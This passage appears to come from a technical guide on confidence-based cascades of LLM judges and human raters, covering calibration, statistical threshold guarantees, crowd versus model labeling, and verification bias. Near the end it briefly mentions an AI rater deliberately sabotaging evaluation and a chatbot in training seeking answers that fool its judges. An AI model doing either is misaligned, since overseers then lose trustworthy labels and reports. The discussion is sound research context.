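In 2024, neither worked well for preference judgments. Jung and colleagues compared both with their own method, *simulated annotators*. They showed the judge five examples of one person's preferences and asked it to predict that person's choice on the new pair. They repeated this for five people and averaged the probabilities, so confidence was low when the simulated people disagreed. The table gives their results on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

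| Judge | Measure | Label probability | Stated confidence | Simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Calibration error | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.095 |
| | AUROC | 0.642 | 0.550 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Calibration error | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.075 |
| | AUROC | 0.457 | 0.490 | 0.632 |

The method's name is somewhat misleading. When Jung and colleagues replaced the preferences in the examples with random ones, GPT-4-turbo's calibration error was still only 0.113, so most of the improvement came from averaging five differently prompted runs and only a little from imitating real people. On real chatbot conversations, going from one simulated annotator to five raised their cascade's coverage from 60.9% to 63.2% but more than quadrupled its cost.

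Judges' stated confidence has become better calibrated since then. Hsiao tested a prompt that warns the judge that it has been overconfident in the past and tells it to argue for both answers before deciding. On checks of whether a text was faithful to its source, the prompt reduced GPT-5.4's calibration error from 12.7% to 9.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from about 9% to under 4%. Nearly all the improvement came from the warning. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of the older models in the test, such as GPT-4o, by 1.8 points on average and raised that of the newer ones by 0.7.

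Hsiao could compare stated confidence with label probabilities only on OpenAI's models. As the task became more subjective, the score based on probabilities held up better with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence held up better with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But an operator can't assume that a newer judge is better calibrated, because *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer ones weren't always. It also found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

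*Agreement across repeated samples* is how often the same answer recurs when the operator asks the same question several times. Measuring it requires no access to probabilities. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement with other scores on 50 very hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated best with correctness, at 0.31 against 0.21 for stated confidence, but stated confidence was better for selecting a set of answers to keep. With so few questions, chance could explain both differences. The study concluded that none of the scores was reliable enough to use alone.

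For pairs of answers, a more targeted form of repetition is to swap the order. *SCOPE* (2026) has the judge assess each pair both ways and averages the two probabilities for answer A into *p̄*. The uncertainty score is the entropy

$$
s=-\big[\bar p\ln\bar p+(1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\big].
$$

If a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6 and *s* is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. With only a single call, with A first, the pipeline could have kept the label at a probability of 0.9.

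The second call helps some judges more than others. Li and colleagues reversed the order of 1,850 pairs, and JEV's verdict changed on 95 of them. Only 3 of those 95 verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would have escalated nearly all the unstable ones without a second call. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, about half of the verdicts that changed had that level of confidence, and averaging the two orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

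A judge that has learned something false may repeat it in every sample, whatever the order, but *disagreement between judges* can reveal some of these mistakes. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores a model's answer by combining the probabilities that a second model assigns to the words in it. The second model doesn't have to write its own answer. A low score marks the answer for escalation. This method can't catch a mistake that both models would make.

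### A threshold with a guarantee

All of these scores leave open where to put the threshold. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung and colleagues set it from labeled data in a way that comes with a statistical guarantee. The operator chooses a risk limit α, the largest acceptable share of kept labels that disagree with the human majority, and an error level δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding that limit. The procedure looks for a threshold λ such that

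$$
P\big(f(x)=y_{\text{human}}\;\big|\;c(x)\ge\lambda\big)\;\ge\;1-\alpha
$$

holds with probability at least 1 − δ. As before, *f* is the judge's label and *c* its confidence. Together with the option of escalating, they form what the paper calls a *selective evaluator*.

The procedure needs a *calibration set*, a sample of human-labeled items from the same source as the items the judge will later label. Jung and colleagues used 500 items in their main experiments. The judge also labels these items. For any candidate threshold, the operator can then count the items the judge would keep (*n*) and how many of those it labeled differently from the humans (*k*).

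The observed rate *k*/*n* may be low by luck, so the procedure replaces it with an upper bound:

$$
R^{+}(\lambda)=\max\big\{R:\;P(\text{Bin}(n,R)\le k)\ge\delta\big\}.
$$

Bin(*n*, *R*) is the number of disagreements among *n* items when each item has probability *R* of being a disagreement. *R*⁺ is the highest true disagreement rate at which the probability of seeing *k* or fewer disagreements is at least δ. The bound is exact in that it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

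Suppose the operator sets the risk limit at 10% and the error level at 0.1, and a threshold keeps 200 calibration items. If 12 of the kept labels disagree with the human ones, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. If 16 disagree, the observed rate is 8%, still under the limit, but the upper bound is about 11%, so the threshold fails. If the true rate were 10%, 12 or fewer disagreements would occur only about 3% of the time, but 16 or fewer would occur about one time in five, which is too often to rule that rate out. The threshold can pass with at most 14 disagreements. With a smaller sample, the observed rate must be much lower to pass. If the threshold keeps only 50 items, it fails with two disagreements.

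The procedure tests thresholds from strict to lax, starting near 1, and stops when the upper bound exceeds the limit. It then uses the last threshold that passed. Testing many thresholds normally requires a correction, since one of them might pass by luck. The fixed order makes this unnecessary, because the procedure can only choose a threshold that is too lax if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. The starting threshold must keep enough items, however. At the settings in the example, a threshold that keeps fewer than 22 items would fail even with no errors.

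For a chain of judges, the operator divides δ by the number of judges and repeats the procedure at each tier, using only the calibration items that earlier judges escalated. The whole chain's disagreement rate is an average of the tiers' rates, so it stays within the limit if every tier's rate does.

Jung and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a set of human choices between summaries, with a target of 90% agreement and an error level of 0.1. The judges, in order, were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long obsolete. They split the data at random into calibration and test items 1,000 times and counted the runs in which the kept labels reached the target.

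| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, keeping labels with confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Three judges, same threshold of 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, laxest threshold with observed disagreement below 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three judges, full procedure | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Using the judges' confidence without adjusting it failed in most runs, and in every run once the chain included the weaker models. Mistral-7B was so overconfident that it produced about 60% of the labels in that version. Fitting the threshold to labeled data without the upper bound succeeded only slightly more than half the time, because a threshold chosen for having an observed rate just under the limit will often have a true rate just over it. The full procedure succeeded at about the guaranteed rate, but it left 44% of the items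 without a label.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the judge's agreement with human labels, so it is only as reliable as those labels. If the people who labeled the calibration set preferred a friendly four-paragraph response to one that correctly warned about warfarin, a judge with the same preference would still meet the guarantee.

The limit on disagreement also applies only to the average over all kept items. A judge that disagrees with people on 5% of everyday questions and 30% of medical ones meets a 10% limit if a fifth of the kept items are medical. An operator who needs the limit to hold for medical questions has to calibrate on them separately.

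The mathematics assumes that new items come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The kept labels still reached the target in at least 90% of runs, though with a target of 85%, coverage was 55%, compared with 63% in the ordinary test. But all the questions came from users of the same site. A new subject or style of answer could change the relation between confidence and agreement much more, and the procedure would not detect it. Replacing the judge or rewording its prompt also makes the old threshold invalid.

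Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also weakens the guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the same exact bound for a judge that checks factual answers. If the judge is unsure, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still unsure, it flags the item for human review. The method uses one threshold before the search and another after it, and selects the pair with the highest coverage among all pairs that pass. The bound is valid for a pair fixed in advance, but when thousands of pairs are tested, some may pass by luck.

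Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a cautious version that divides the error level by the number of pairs. With 10,000 pairs, a risk limit of 10% and an error level of 0.05, a pair would need at least 116 kept items with no errors to pass, instead of 29.

Testing thresholds in order also relies on agreement rising with confidence. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) found that it doesn't always do so when the judge chooses among more than two answers. The paper proposes having the judge first draw up a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer, then either choose from it or escalate the item.

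### JEV with GPT-6 as its fallback

In September 2026, Li and colleagues tested their cascade of JEV and GPT-6, allowing it to lose at most two percentage points of accuracy compared with sending everything to GPT-6. *Trust or Escalate* instead limited how often the kept labels could be wrong.

In the main trial, they chose a threshold of 0.9 on 96 pairs and froze it before looking at any results on the other 1,610. Most of these came from RewardBench, a collection of ordinary preference pairs, and the rest from JudgeBench. They later ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sources where they expected JEV to be weak. One was PPE, where each pair has a correct and an incorrect answer to a question in an area such as mathematics or programming. The other was part of JudgeBench with answers from a different model.

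| Pairs | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 24.8% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 64.8% | 67% |
| Main trial, total (1,610) | 90.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 31.5% | 41% |
| PPE, live (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new part, live (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91% |
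| Live test, total (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 76% |

The 41% in the main trial depends heavily on the mix of items, because five in six pairs came from RewardBench, where JEV does as well as GPT-6. On the new material, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it escalated 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. It was also hardly faster, typically taking 1.87 seconds per pair compared with 1.91 for GPT-6.

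For the live test, Li and colleagues chose thresholds by a stricter rule than in the main trial. On each labeled pair *i*, let *d*ᵢ be 1 if only the cascade is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. The original rule took the laxest threshold at which the average of *d* was no worse than −0.02. The new one requires

$$
\bar d-1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}\;\ge\;-0.02,
$$

where *s*_d is the standard deviation of the *d*ᵢ and *n* the number of labeled pairs. The left side is a lower bound on the true average, at roughly 95% confidence.

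On the 100 labeled PPE pairs, the cascade lost exactly two points at a threshold of 0.9. The original rule accepted that loss, but the lower bound was −4.3 points, so the stricter rule raised the threshold to 0.95. For the new part of JudgeBench, the stricter rule set it at 0.99. In simulations on the earlier pairs, cascades set by the original rule lost more than two points in 40 to 50% of draws, regardless of the number of labels. With about 100 labels, the stricter rule reduced this to about 5%, and to under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold.

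The rule is less conservative than the exact bound in *Trust or Escalate*. If the cascade and GPT-6 do equally well on every labeled pair, *s*_d is zero and the rule makes no allowance for sampling error, however small the sample. After 100 pairs without a loss, an exact bound at the same confidence level would allow a true loss rate of about 3%.

The original rule had already failed once in the main trial. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the fallback, it set the threshold at 0.7, and the cascade lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set the threshold came from JudgeBench. In a later analysis with GPT-6 as the fallback, the cascade could stay within half a point of GPT-6 without escalating anything on RewardBench, but it had to escalate 90% of the pairs on JudgeBench.

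The cascade works as well as it does because JEV is seldom confident when it is wrong. In single calls, JEV gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on 21% of its errors on RewardBench and 12% of its errors on JudgeBench. The corresponding figures were 41% and 25% for GPT-6, and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A more accurate judge can therefore be a worse first tier if it is more often confident when wrong.

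JEV's confidence is less informative when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, as in the warfarin pair. Li and colleagues tested this on RM-Bench, which presents the same content in plainer and more elaborate styles. Among labels with confidence of at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and on 7.9% when the worse answer was. On pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would have scored one point below GPT-6. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6, but would have escalated 76% of the pairs.

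The quality of the confidence score also determines how much money a cheap judge can save. Li and colleagues repeated the main trial with GPT-4.1 mini in place of JEV. The cascade stayed within a point of GPT-6 on both benchmarks, but the threshold it needed let GPT-4.1 mini keep only 8% of the JudgeBench pairs, and the cascade cost 98% as much as GPT-6 alone. JEV is no longer the only model with good confidence scores. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with a similar design. Six were about as accurate as JEV, and several had confidence scores that better separated their errors from their correct answers. The researchers did not test any of these models in a cascade, and none of their cascades had a human tier.

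## What human raters add on the items a machine finds hard

Adding a human tier above an automated judge changes only the labels of escalated items, so the resulting gain in accuracy over the judge alone is

$$
a_{\text{cascade}}-a_{\text{judge}}=d\,(h-j),
$$

where *d* is the share of items escalated, and *h* and *j* are the accuracies of the human tier and the judge on those items. People who are less accurate than the judge overall can still improve the labels if they do better on the items it escalates.

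*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. The items were 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority vote was the answer key.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now obsolete, as the automated judge. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, assessed each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The judge's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

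The human tier consisted of 475 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for hiring study participants. Its filters selected for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote was right more often. The table shows the results with a threshold of 0.62. The figures for kept sentences follow from the other two columns.

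| Labels from | All 1,918 sentences | 1,638 kept | 280 escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 87.7% | 92% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of raters alone | 80.6% | 82% | 71.3% |
| Cascade | 89.3% | 92% | 71.3% |

Both the judge and the raters were less accurate on the escalated sentences than on the ones the judge kept, but the judge's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the raters' by only 11. The raters got 30 more of the 280 escalated sentences right than the judge did, which accounts for the whole gain of 1.6 points. According to an appendix to the paper, the majority vote was 84.7% accurate overall, which is below the judge's accuracy. Even perfect raters could have raised the total only to about 93.5%, because the judge kept about 125 sentences that it had labeled incorrectly.

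Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same 1,918 sentences they used to measure accuracy, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The 89.3% accuracy is therefore probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the judge alone, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

### What to show the raters

Before the judge escalates a sentence, it searches the web and writes out its reasoning. Using this work could save raters effort, but the judge's verdicts on these sentences are right less often than the raters' own. Jain and colleagues divided Prolific workers into ten groups. One group worked unassisted, and each of the others saw a different selection from the judge's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One assisted group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

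Only one form of assistance significantly improved raters' accuracy on the 280 escalated sentences. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters. These figures are for individual raters because the groups were too small for useful majority votes.

A rater can correct the judge's wrong verdicts but can also overturn its right ones. The judge was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on about 111. The table uses the study's percentages to calculate how many verdicts raters would correct or wrongly overturn, with one rater per sentence.

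| What raters saw | Accuracy | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 111) | Right verdicts overturned (of 169) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 67.3% | 68 | 49 | 19 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 71 | 35 | 36 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 50 | 24 | 26 |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts overturned the fewest right verdicts, but they also accepted many wrong ones that unassisted raters would have caught. This *over-reliance* occurred even though raters saw a warning that the information could be misleading. Showing them the judge's confidence, which was always low on these sentences, didn't prevent it. Raters who saw only a verdict and a confidence score also over-relied on the judge, while those who saw only a verdict showed no statistically significant over-reliance.

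The debate group had the lowest accuracy, at 64.9%, though the difference from unassisted raters could be due to chance. Its members had to read twice as much text as any other group, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. The bonus helped unassisted raters do better on the sentences the judge had got wrong, but raters who saw the judge's reasoning and verdicts relied on them as much as before. All forms of assistance also made raters slower, so an operator who pays by the hour pays more for each label.

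The benefit of showing evidence is uncertain. It was the only significant improvement among nine comparisons (*p* = 0.023), and it did not last.

### How practice changed the result

To get enough ratings for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with a larger group. The vote was right on 84.5% of the escalated sentences, which raised the cascade's accuracy to 91.3%, the study's best result. Showing evidence appears to have added two points to the 89.3% that the cascade achieved with unassisted raters.

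But the raters had also changed. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, and workers could take part again in later rounds, so many of the later raters had practiced the task. In the run that produced 91.3%, individual raters scored 75.1% on the escalated sentences. Unassisted individuals scored 74.1% in a later round with practiced workers, so practice may explain much of the gain.

In that later round, the cascade reached 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw evidence, a negligible difference. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on the escalated sentences, worse than unassisted raters. This round collected fewer labels per sentence than the 91.3% run, so the majority votes from the two are not directly comparable. Comparing groups within the round is fairer and shows no benefit from assistance.

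Individual accuracy on the escalated sentences was about seven points higher in the third round's unassisted group than in the second's. Showing evidence to less practiced raters had added six points. Operators may therefore gain as much from keeping experienced workers as from giving them a better interface.

### When escalation makes labels worse

By the same formula, the cascade loses accuracy when the human tier is less accurate than the judge on the escalated items. If the hundreds of paid DeepMind raters had been right on only 55% of the 280 sentences, the cascade's accuracy would have been 86.9%, lower than the judge's alone.

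Escalation was worthwhile because human raters beat a 2024 model by 11 points. A better judge could erase that advantage by labeling more of the same sentences correctly, or by escalating only sentences that people can't settle either.

More recent comparisons suggest that crowd workers often have no such advantage. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* compared models and human annotators on labeling whether "they" referred to a group, people in general or one specific person. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. Crowd workers averaged about 69%, and those who had listed English language as an expertise did no better than the rest. A majority vote across 48 of the annotators, including some local linguistics students, reached 86.2%.

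The study did not test escalation, so its averages don't rule out a useful human tier. One student scored 95.7%, higher than any model, and the best model scored 89.9% on the items that student labeled. Adding a tier of workers selected for scores like this might well improve the labels, but selecting workers by what they say about themselves probably would not.

The setup in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* is closer to a cascade. Its researchers hired 165 crowd workers to label political texts, and chose half of the texts because 13 language models disagreed about them most. Two randomly chosen workers were 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on these texts than on the ones where the models agreed most. So if an operator escalates items because models disagree, crowd workers are likely to disagree on them too.

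Three doctoral students in political science labeled the same texts, and recent models also agreed with them more closely than the crowd did. The students were the paper's authors and disagreed among themselves on many texts, so this doesn't prove the crowd was wrong. But it gives an operator little reason to prefer the crowd's labels to a good model's.

Some disagreements come from unclear instructions, and adding raters can't fix those. When the researchers rewrote the instructions for one of the tasks, agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most recent models also agreed more with the students. If a problem like this explains why a judge escalates certain items, rewriting the instructions once may be cheaper than buying more opinions on every item.

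### Where people still have the advantage

The evidence that crowd workers outperform models comes mainly from subjective tasks and older models. Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, had four models, including GPT-4o, rate questions a search engine asks to clarify a vague query. The models struggled to match crowd workers' ratings of qualities such as coverage and the order of the options. Sending only doubtful items to people reduced human work by 24 to 45% with little loss of quality.

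The reference labels in that study were the crowd's own majority votes, so the models could at best equal the crowd. Using those votes is reasonable for learning which questions ordinary users find helpful, but it would be a poor way to find out whether the models or the crowd are better at checking facts.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also describes humans as better than models at handling sarcasm, ambiguity and subtle context, and *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes models as weak on hate speech. Both cite earlier research for these claims, so an operator should test them again on a current model before paying for a human tier.

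Human raters can also help when their labels are scored as errors. The instructions in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* classified "everyone" and "no one" as plural, although both looked generic under the instructions' own general rule. Many participants followed the general rule and lost points. Their comments exposed the inconsistency, and the researcher revised the categories. Models tended to follow the instructions as written, so their labels would not have revealed the flaw.

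### Companies that have cut back the middle tier

Some companies have moved away from generalist labelers. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 people, a third of its data annotation team, according to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025). An internal email announced a shift from general tutors to specialists, and Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) described the layoffs as a step toward a tenfold increase in specialists. This shift removes generalists from the middle of the pipeline and adds experts at the top.

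Amazon has withdrawn from the business on a larger scale. In 2026, it announced that Mechanical Turk, a 21-year-old marketplace where people did small tasks for a few cents each, would close on September 30. Amazon gave no reason beyond "an assessment" in the notice, which is quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*. It had also stopped accepting new customers for Augmented AI, a service that routes machine predictions to human reviewers, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Existing customers can still use it.

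These decisions are weak evidence about the quality of crowd labels. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* quotes a worker organizer who said Amazon had been investing less in the platform while competitors gained ground. Competitors include Prolific, which still supplies ordinary raters, though many newer companies focus on specialists. Some workers had also begun using language models to do the tasks, which reduces the value of paying for a human opinion.

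### Whether to keep a crowd tier

The most direct argument for keeping people is that they make different mistakes from the judge. Unassisted raters in the DeepMind study were right on about 61% of the escalated sentences that the judge got wrong. Jain and colleagues add that a team of people and models may be harder to exploit than either alone, because a chatbot in training would have to find answers that fool both. But in a confidence cascade, an answer that fools the judge completely never reaches a person, so this protection works only if people also see some of the items the judge would keep.

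Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition the authority on human preferences, and that models may fail to predict what people want in new situations. This is a strong reason to ask people which of two jokes is funnier, but it doesn't make crowd workers an authority on drug interactions. If most of them prefer the friendly answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, their labels correctly record that preference, but the operator still needs a physician to find the safer answer.

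Jain and colleagues also worry that a sufficiently capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the process. That is a reason to keep some human oversight, but an operator could use regular expert checks for this instead of a crowd tier.

The main argument against the crowd is that a stronger model can do the same job for much less money. In the invented batch of 100,000 items, the crowd tier received 15,000 items and cost $15,000. GPT-6 Astra, at about $12 per thousand judgments, would cost about $180 for the same items. Suppose that the crowd and the model could each settle 12,000 of them and that a wrong label does $100 of damage. To justify its price, the crowd would have to make about 148 fewer errors than the model, or be 1.2 percentage points more accurate on the settled items. If a wrong label does only $10 of damage, the required difference rises to about 12 points.

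The crowd could meet the lower requirement on some tasks, so the operator has to measure. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a statistical test for replacing human annotators that needs at least three of them and 50 to 100 labeled items. It leaves out each annotator *j* in turn and compares that person's labels and the model's with those of the remaining annotators. Let *m*ⱼ be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as annotator *j* does, and *q*ⱼ the share on which annotator *j* matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count toward both. The model wins against annotator *j* if the data show, with statistical significance, that

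$$
m_j>q_j-\varepsilon,
$$

where ε is an allowance for the greater cost of human labels. The model passes if it wins against at least half the annotators. At least one of the six models they tried passed on nine of their ten datasets, and those models are now well out of date.

The operator of a cascade should run this test on escalated items rather than a random sample of all items. The DeepMind judge was more accurate than the raters overall, so a test on all 1,918 sentences could have supported dropping the raters, even though they improved its labels on the hardest 280. The operator should also test the model that would replace the crowd, not the judge that escalated the items.

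The standard version of the test rewards agreement with the other annotators, so a model that makes the same mistakes can pass it. Calderon and colleagues therefore offer a variant that compares the model with a single expert, which would suit the warfarin question better.

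## Confident errors that no expert sees

A confident error never reaches the human tiers of a confidence cascade, so the wrong label stays, however good the experts are. Even with perfect reviewers, the accuracy of the cascade can't exceed

$$
a_{\max}=1-P(\text{kept, judge wrong}).
$$

In the DeepMind fact-checking study, this ceiling was about 93.5%. The judge that Jain and colleagues trained made about 236 errors on 1,918 sentences, with about 111 among the 280 sentences it escalated and the other 125 among the 1,638 it kept. If reviewers had corrected every escalated error, 1,793 labels would have been right. The study's best cascade reached 91.3%, so better reviewers could have added only about two more points.

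To reach 95%, reviewers would also have had to correct 29 of the kept errors. If they picked kept sentences at random and made no mistakes, they would have needed to read about 380 to find that many errors, on top of the 280 sentences they already had.

Raising the threshold raises the ceiling, but a judge can report complete certainty in a wrong label. In tests by Li and colleagues, JEV reported complete certainty on 2,332 benchmark items. About 50 of those labels disagreed with the benchmark, and no threshold would have escalated them. Some of these disagreements are probably errors in the benchmark. When a team member rechecked 26 fact-checking items that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong, the evidence didn't support the benchmark's label on 24 of them.

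### What the pipeline's records leave out

An operator can't determine the ceiling from the pipeline's own records, because they contain second opinions only on reviewed items. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, and Begg and Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. It arises when researchers compare a new test with a definitive one, such as a biopsy, but doctors biopsy mainly the patients who tested positive on the new test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that checking only the positives overstates the test's sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and understates its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

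A filter cascade has the same bias. Suppose a batch of posts contains 1,000 violations, and the judge flags 700 and discards the other 300 as harmless. Moderators review only flagged posts, so their records include only the violations the judge caught. The judge appears to have missed nothing, although it missed 30%. If it had flagged only 500, the records would still show no misses.

In a confidence cascade, an operator who relies on the review records will underestimate the judge's accuracy. The DeepMind judge was 88% accurate, but an operator who saw only the 280 reviewed sentences would estimate about 60%. The operator would also overestimate the quality of the finished dataset, because reviewers have dealt with every error the operator knows about.

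*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for bounding a judge's accuracy from such records without further assumptions. The lower bound counts every unchecked label as wrong, and the upper bound counts every one as right. The DeepMind judge had 169 correct labels among the 280 reviewed, and 1,638 sentences were not reviewed, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 8.8% to 94.2%.

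Some figures in the records are still reliable. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review in a medical journal, points out that a test's predictive values are unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. In the filter example, the moderators' records correctly show what share of flagged posts are violations. That share is no longer reliable if moderators also pick posts for other reasons, such as a user's complaint.

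To estimate how much the judge misses, the operator has to check some of the items it passed. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction with 500 invented patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which confirms disease in 50. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them turn out to be ill. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. The correction by Begg and Greenes scales each group up to its full size:

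$$
\frac{100\times\frac{50}{75}}{100\times\frac{50}{75}+400\times\frac{5}{40}}=\frac{66.7}{66.7+50}\approx 57\%.
$$

This correction assumes that the patients who had a biopsy are typical of others with the same scan result. The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on a very small count. It would be 77% if 2 of the 40 patients with normal scans had been ill, and 87% if only 1 had been. An operator who checks 40 kept items will get an equally unstable estimate, and one who checks none can't use the formula.

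Researchers have often overlooked the problem. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from the late 1970s found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't recognized. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

### Searching for unknown unknowns

Computer scientists call a confident mistake an *unknown unknown*, because neither the model nor its operator has any sign that something is wrong. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid people to find such mistakes. Their example is a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech, which make up fewer than one page in a thousand. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of other pages, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it missed.

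The researchers asked workers on Mechanical Turk to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong, and designing the task took several attempts. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours for human judges to confirm an error, so they couldn't tell whether they were doing well. The researchers then showed workers the classifier's verdict immediately. Workers then submitted mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The final version had a separate task for each kind of error. It paid a cent for taking part and a bonus that rose with the classifier's confidence, up to 50 cents for a mistake made with complete confidence.

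In the final version, 27% of submissions to the hate-speech classifier exposed an error. The usual check, a random sample with equal numbers from each band of confidence, found errors in 9% of pages. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. The usual check found mostly near misses, but a quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. These errors followed patterns, so an operator could look for similar ones.

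A hit rate of 27% doesn't measure how common errors are, since workers could search the whole web for a page that would fool the classifier. Finding such pages also doesn't correct any label in an existing batch.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, developed an automatic search through a fixed set of confident labels. They give the example of a model that has seen only black dogs and only white or brown cats. It learns to go by color and confidently labels a white dog a cat. Errors like this cluster, so finding one is a clue to where the others are. The search works as follows:

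1. An algorithm groups the confident labels so that the items in each group have similar features and similar confidence.
2. A person checks one random item from each group.
3. The algorithm then favors groups that have yielded many errors for the cost of checking, with an allowance for groups it knows little about. The person checks a random item from the chosen group, and this step repeats until the budget runs out.
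4. As a group runs out of unchecked items, the algorithm gives less weight to its early results.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of film-review snippets, a set of Amazon reviews, and photographs of cats and dogs. They caused the errors deliberately, either by removing some kinds of item from the training data or by training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews. Errors were noticeably more concentrated in the algorithm's groups than in random ones. On the photographs, the search did better than checking random items, those the model was least confident about, or those least like the training data.

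However, the budget was generous, at 20% of the confident labels. In the invented batch of 100,000 items, where the judge keeps 85,000, the same share would be 17,000 expert reviews, costing $850,000. The method also needs features that distinguish the misleading items from the rest. If nothing in the data separates white dogs from white cats, the search is no better than picking at random.

Lakkaraju and colleagues counted any wrong label with a confidence above 0.65 as a confident error. Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many such errors are expected, because a well-calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the labels it gives at 0.7 confidence. They look for kinds of items on which the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. An operator can deal with errors that occur at the stated rate by raising the confidence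 threshold, but items on which the model is overconfident need separate treatment because the stated rate is wrong for them.

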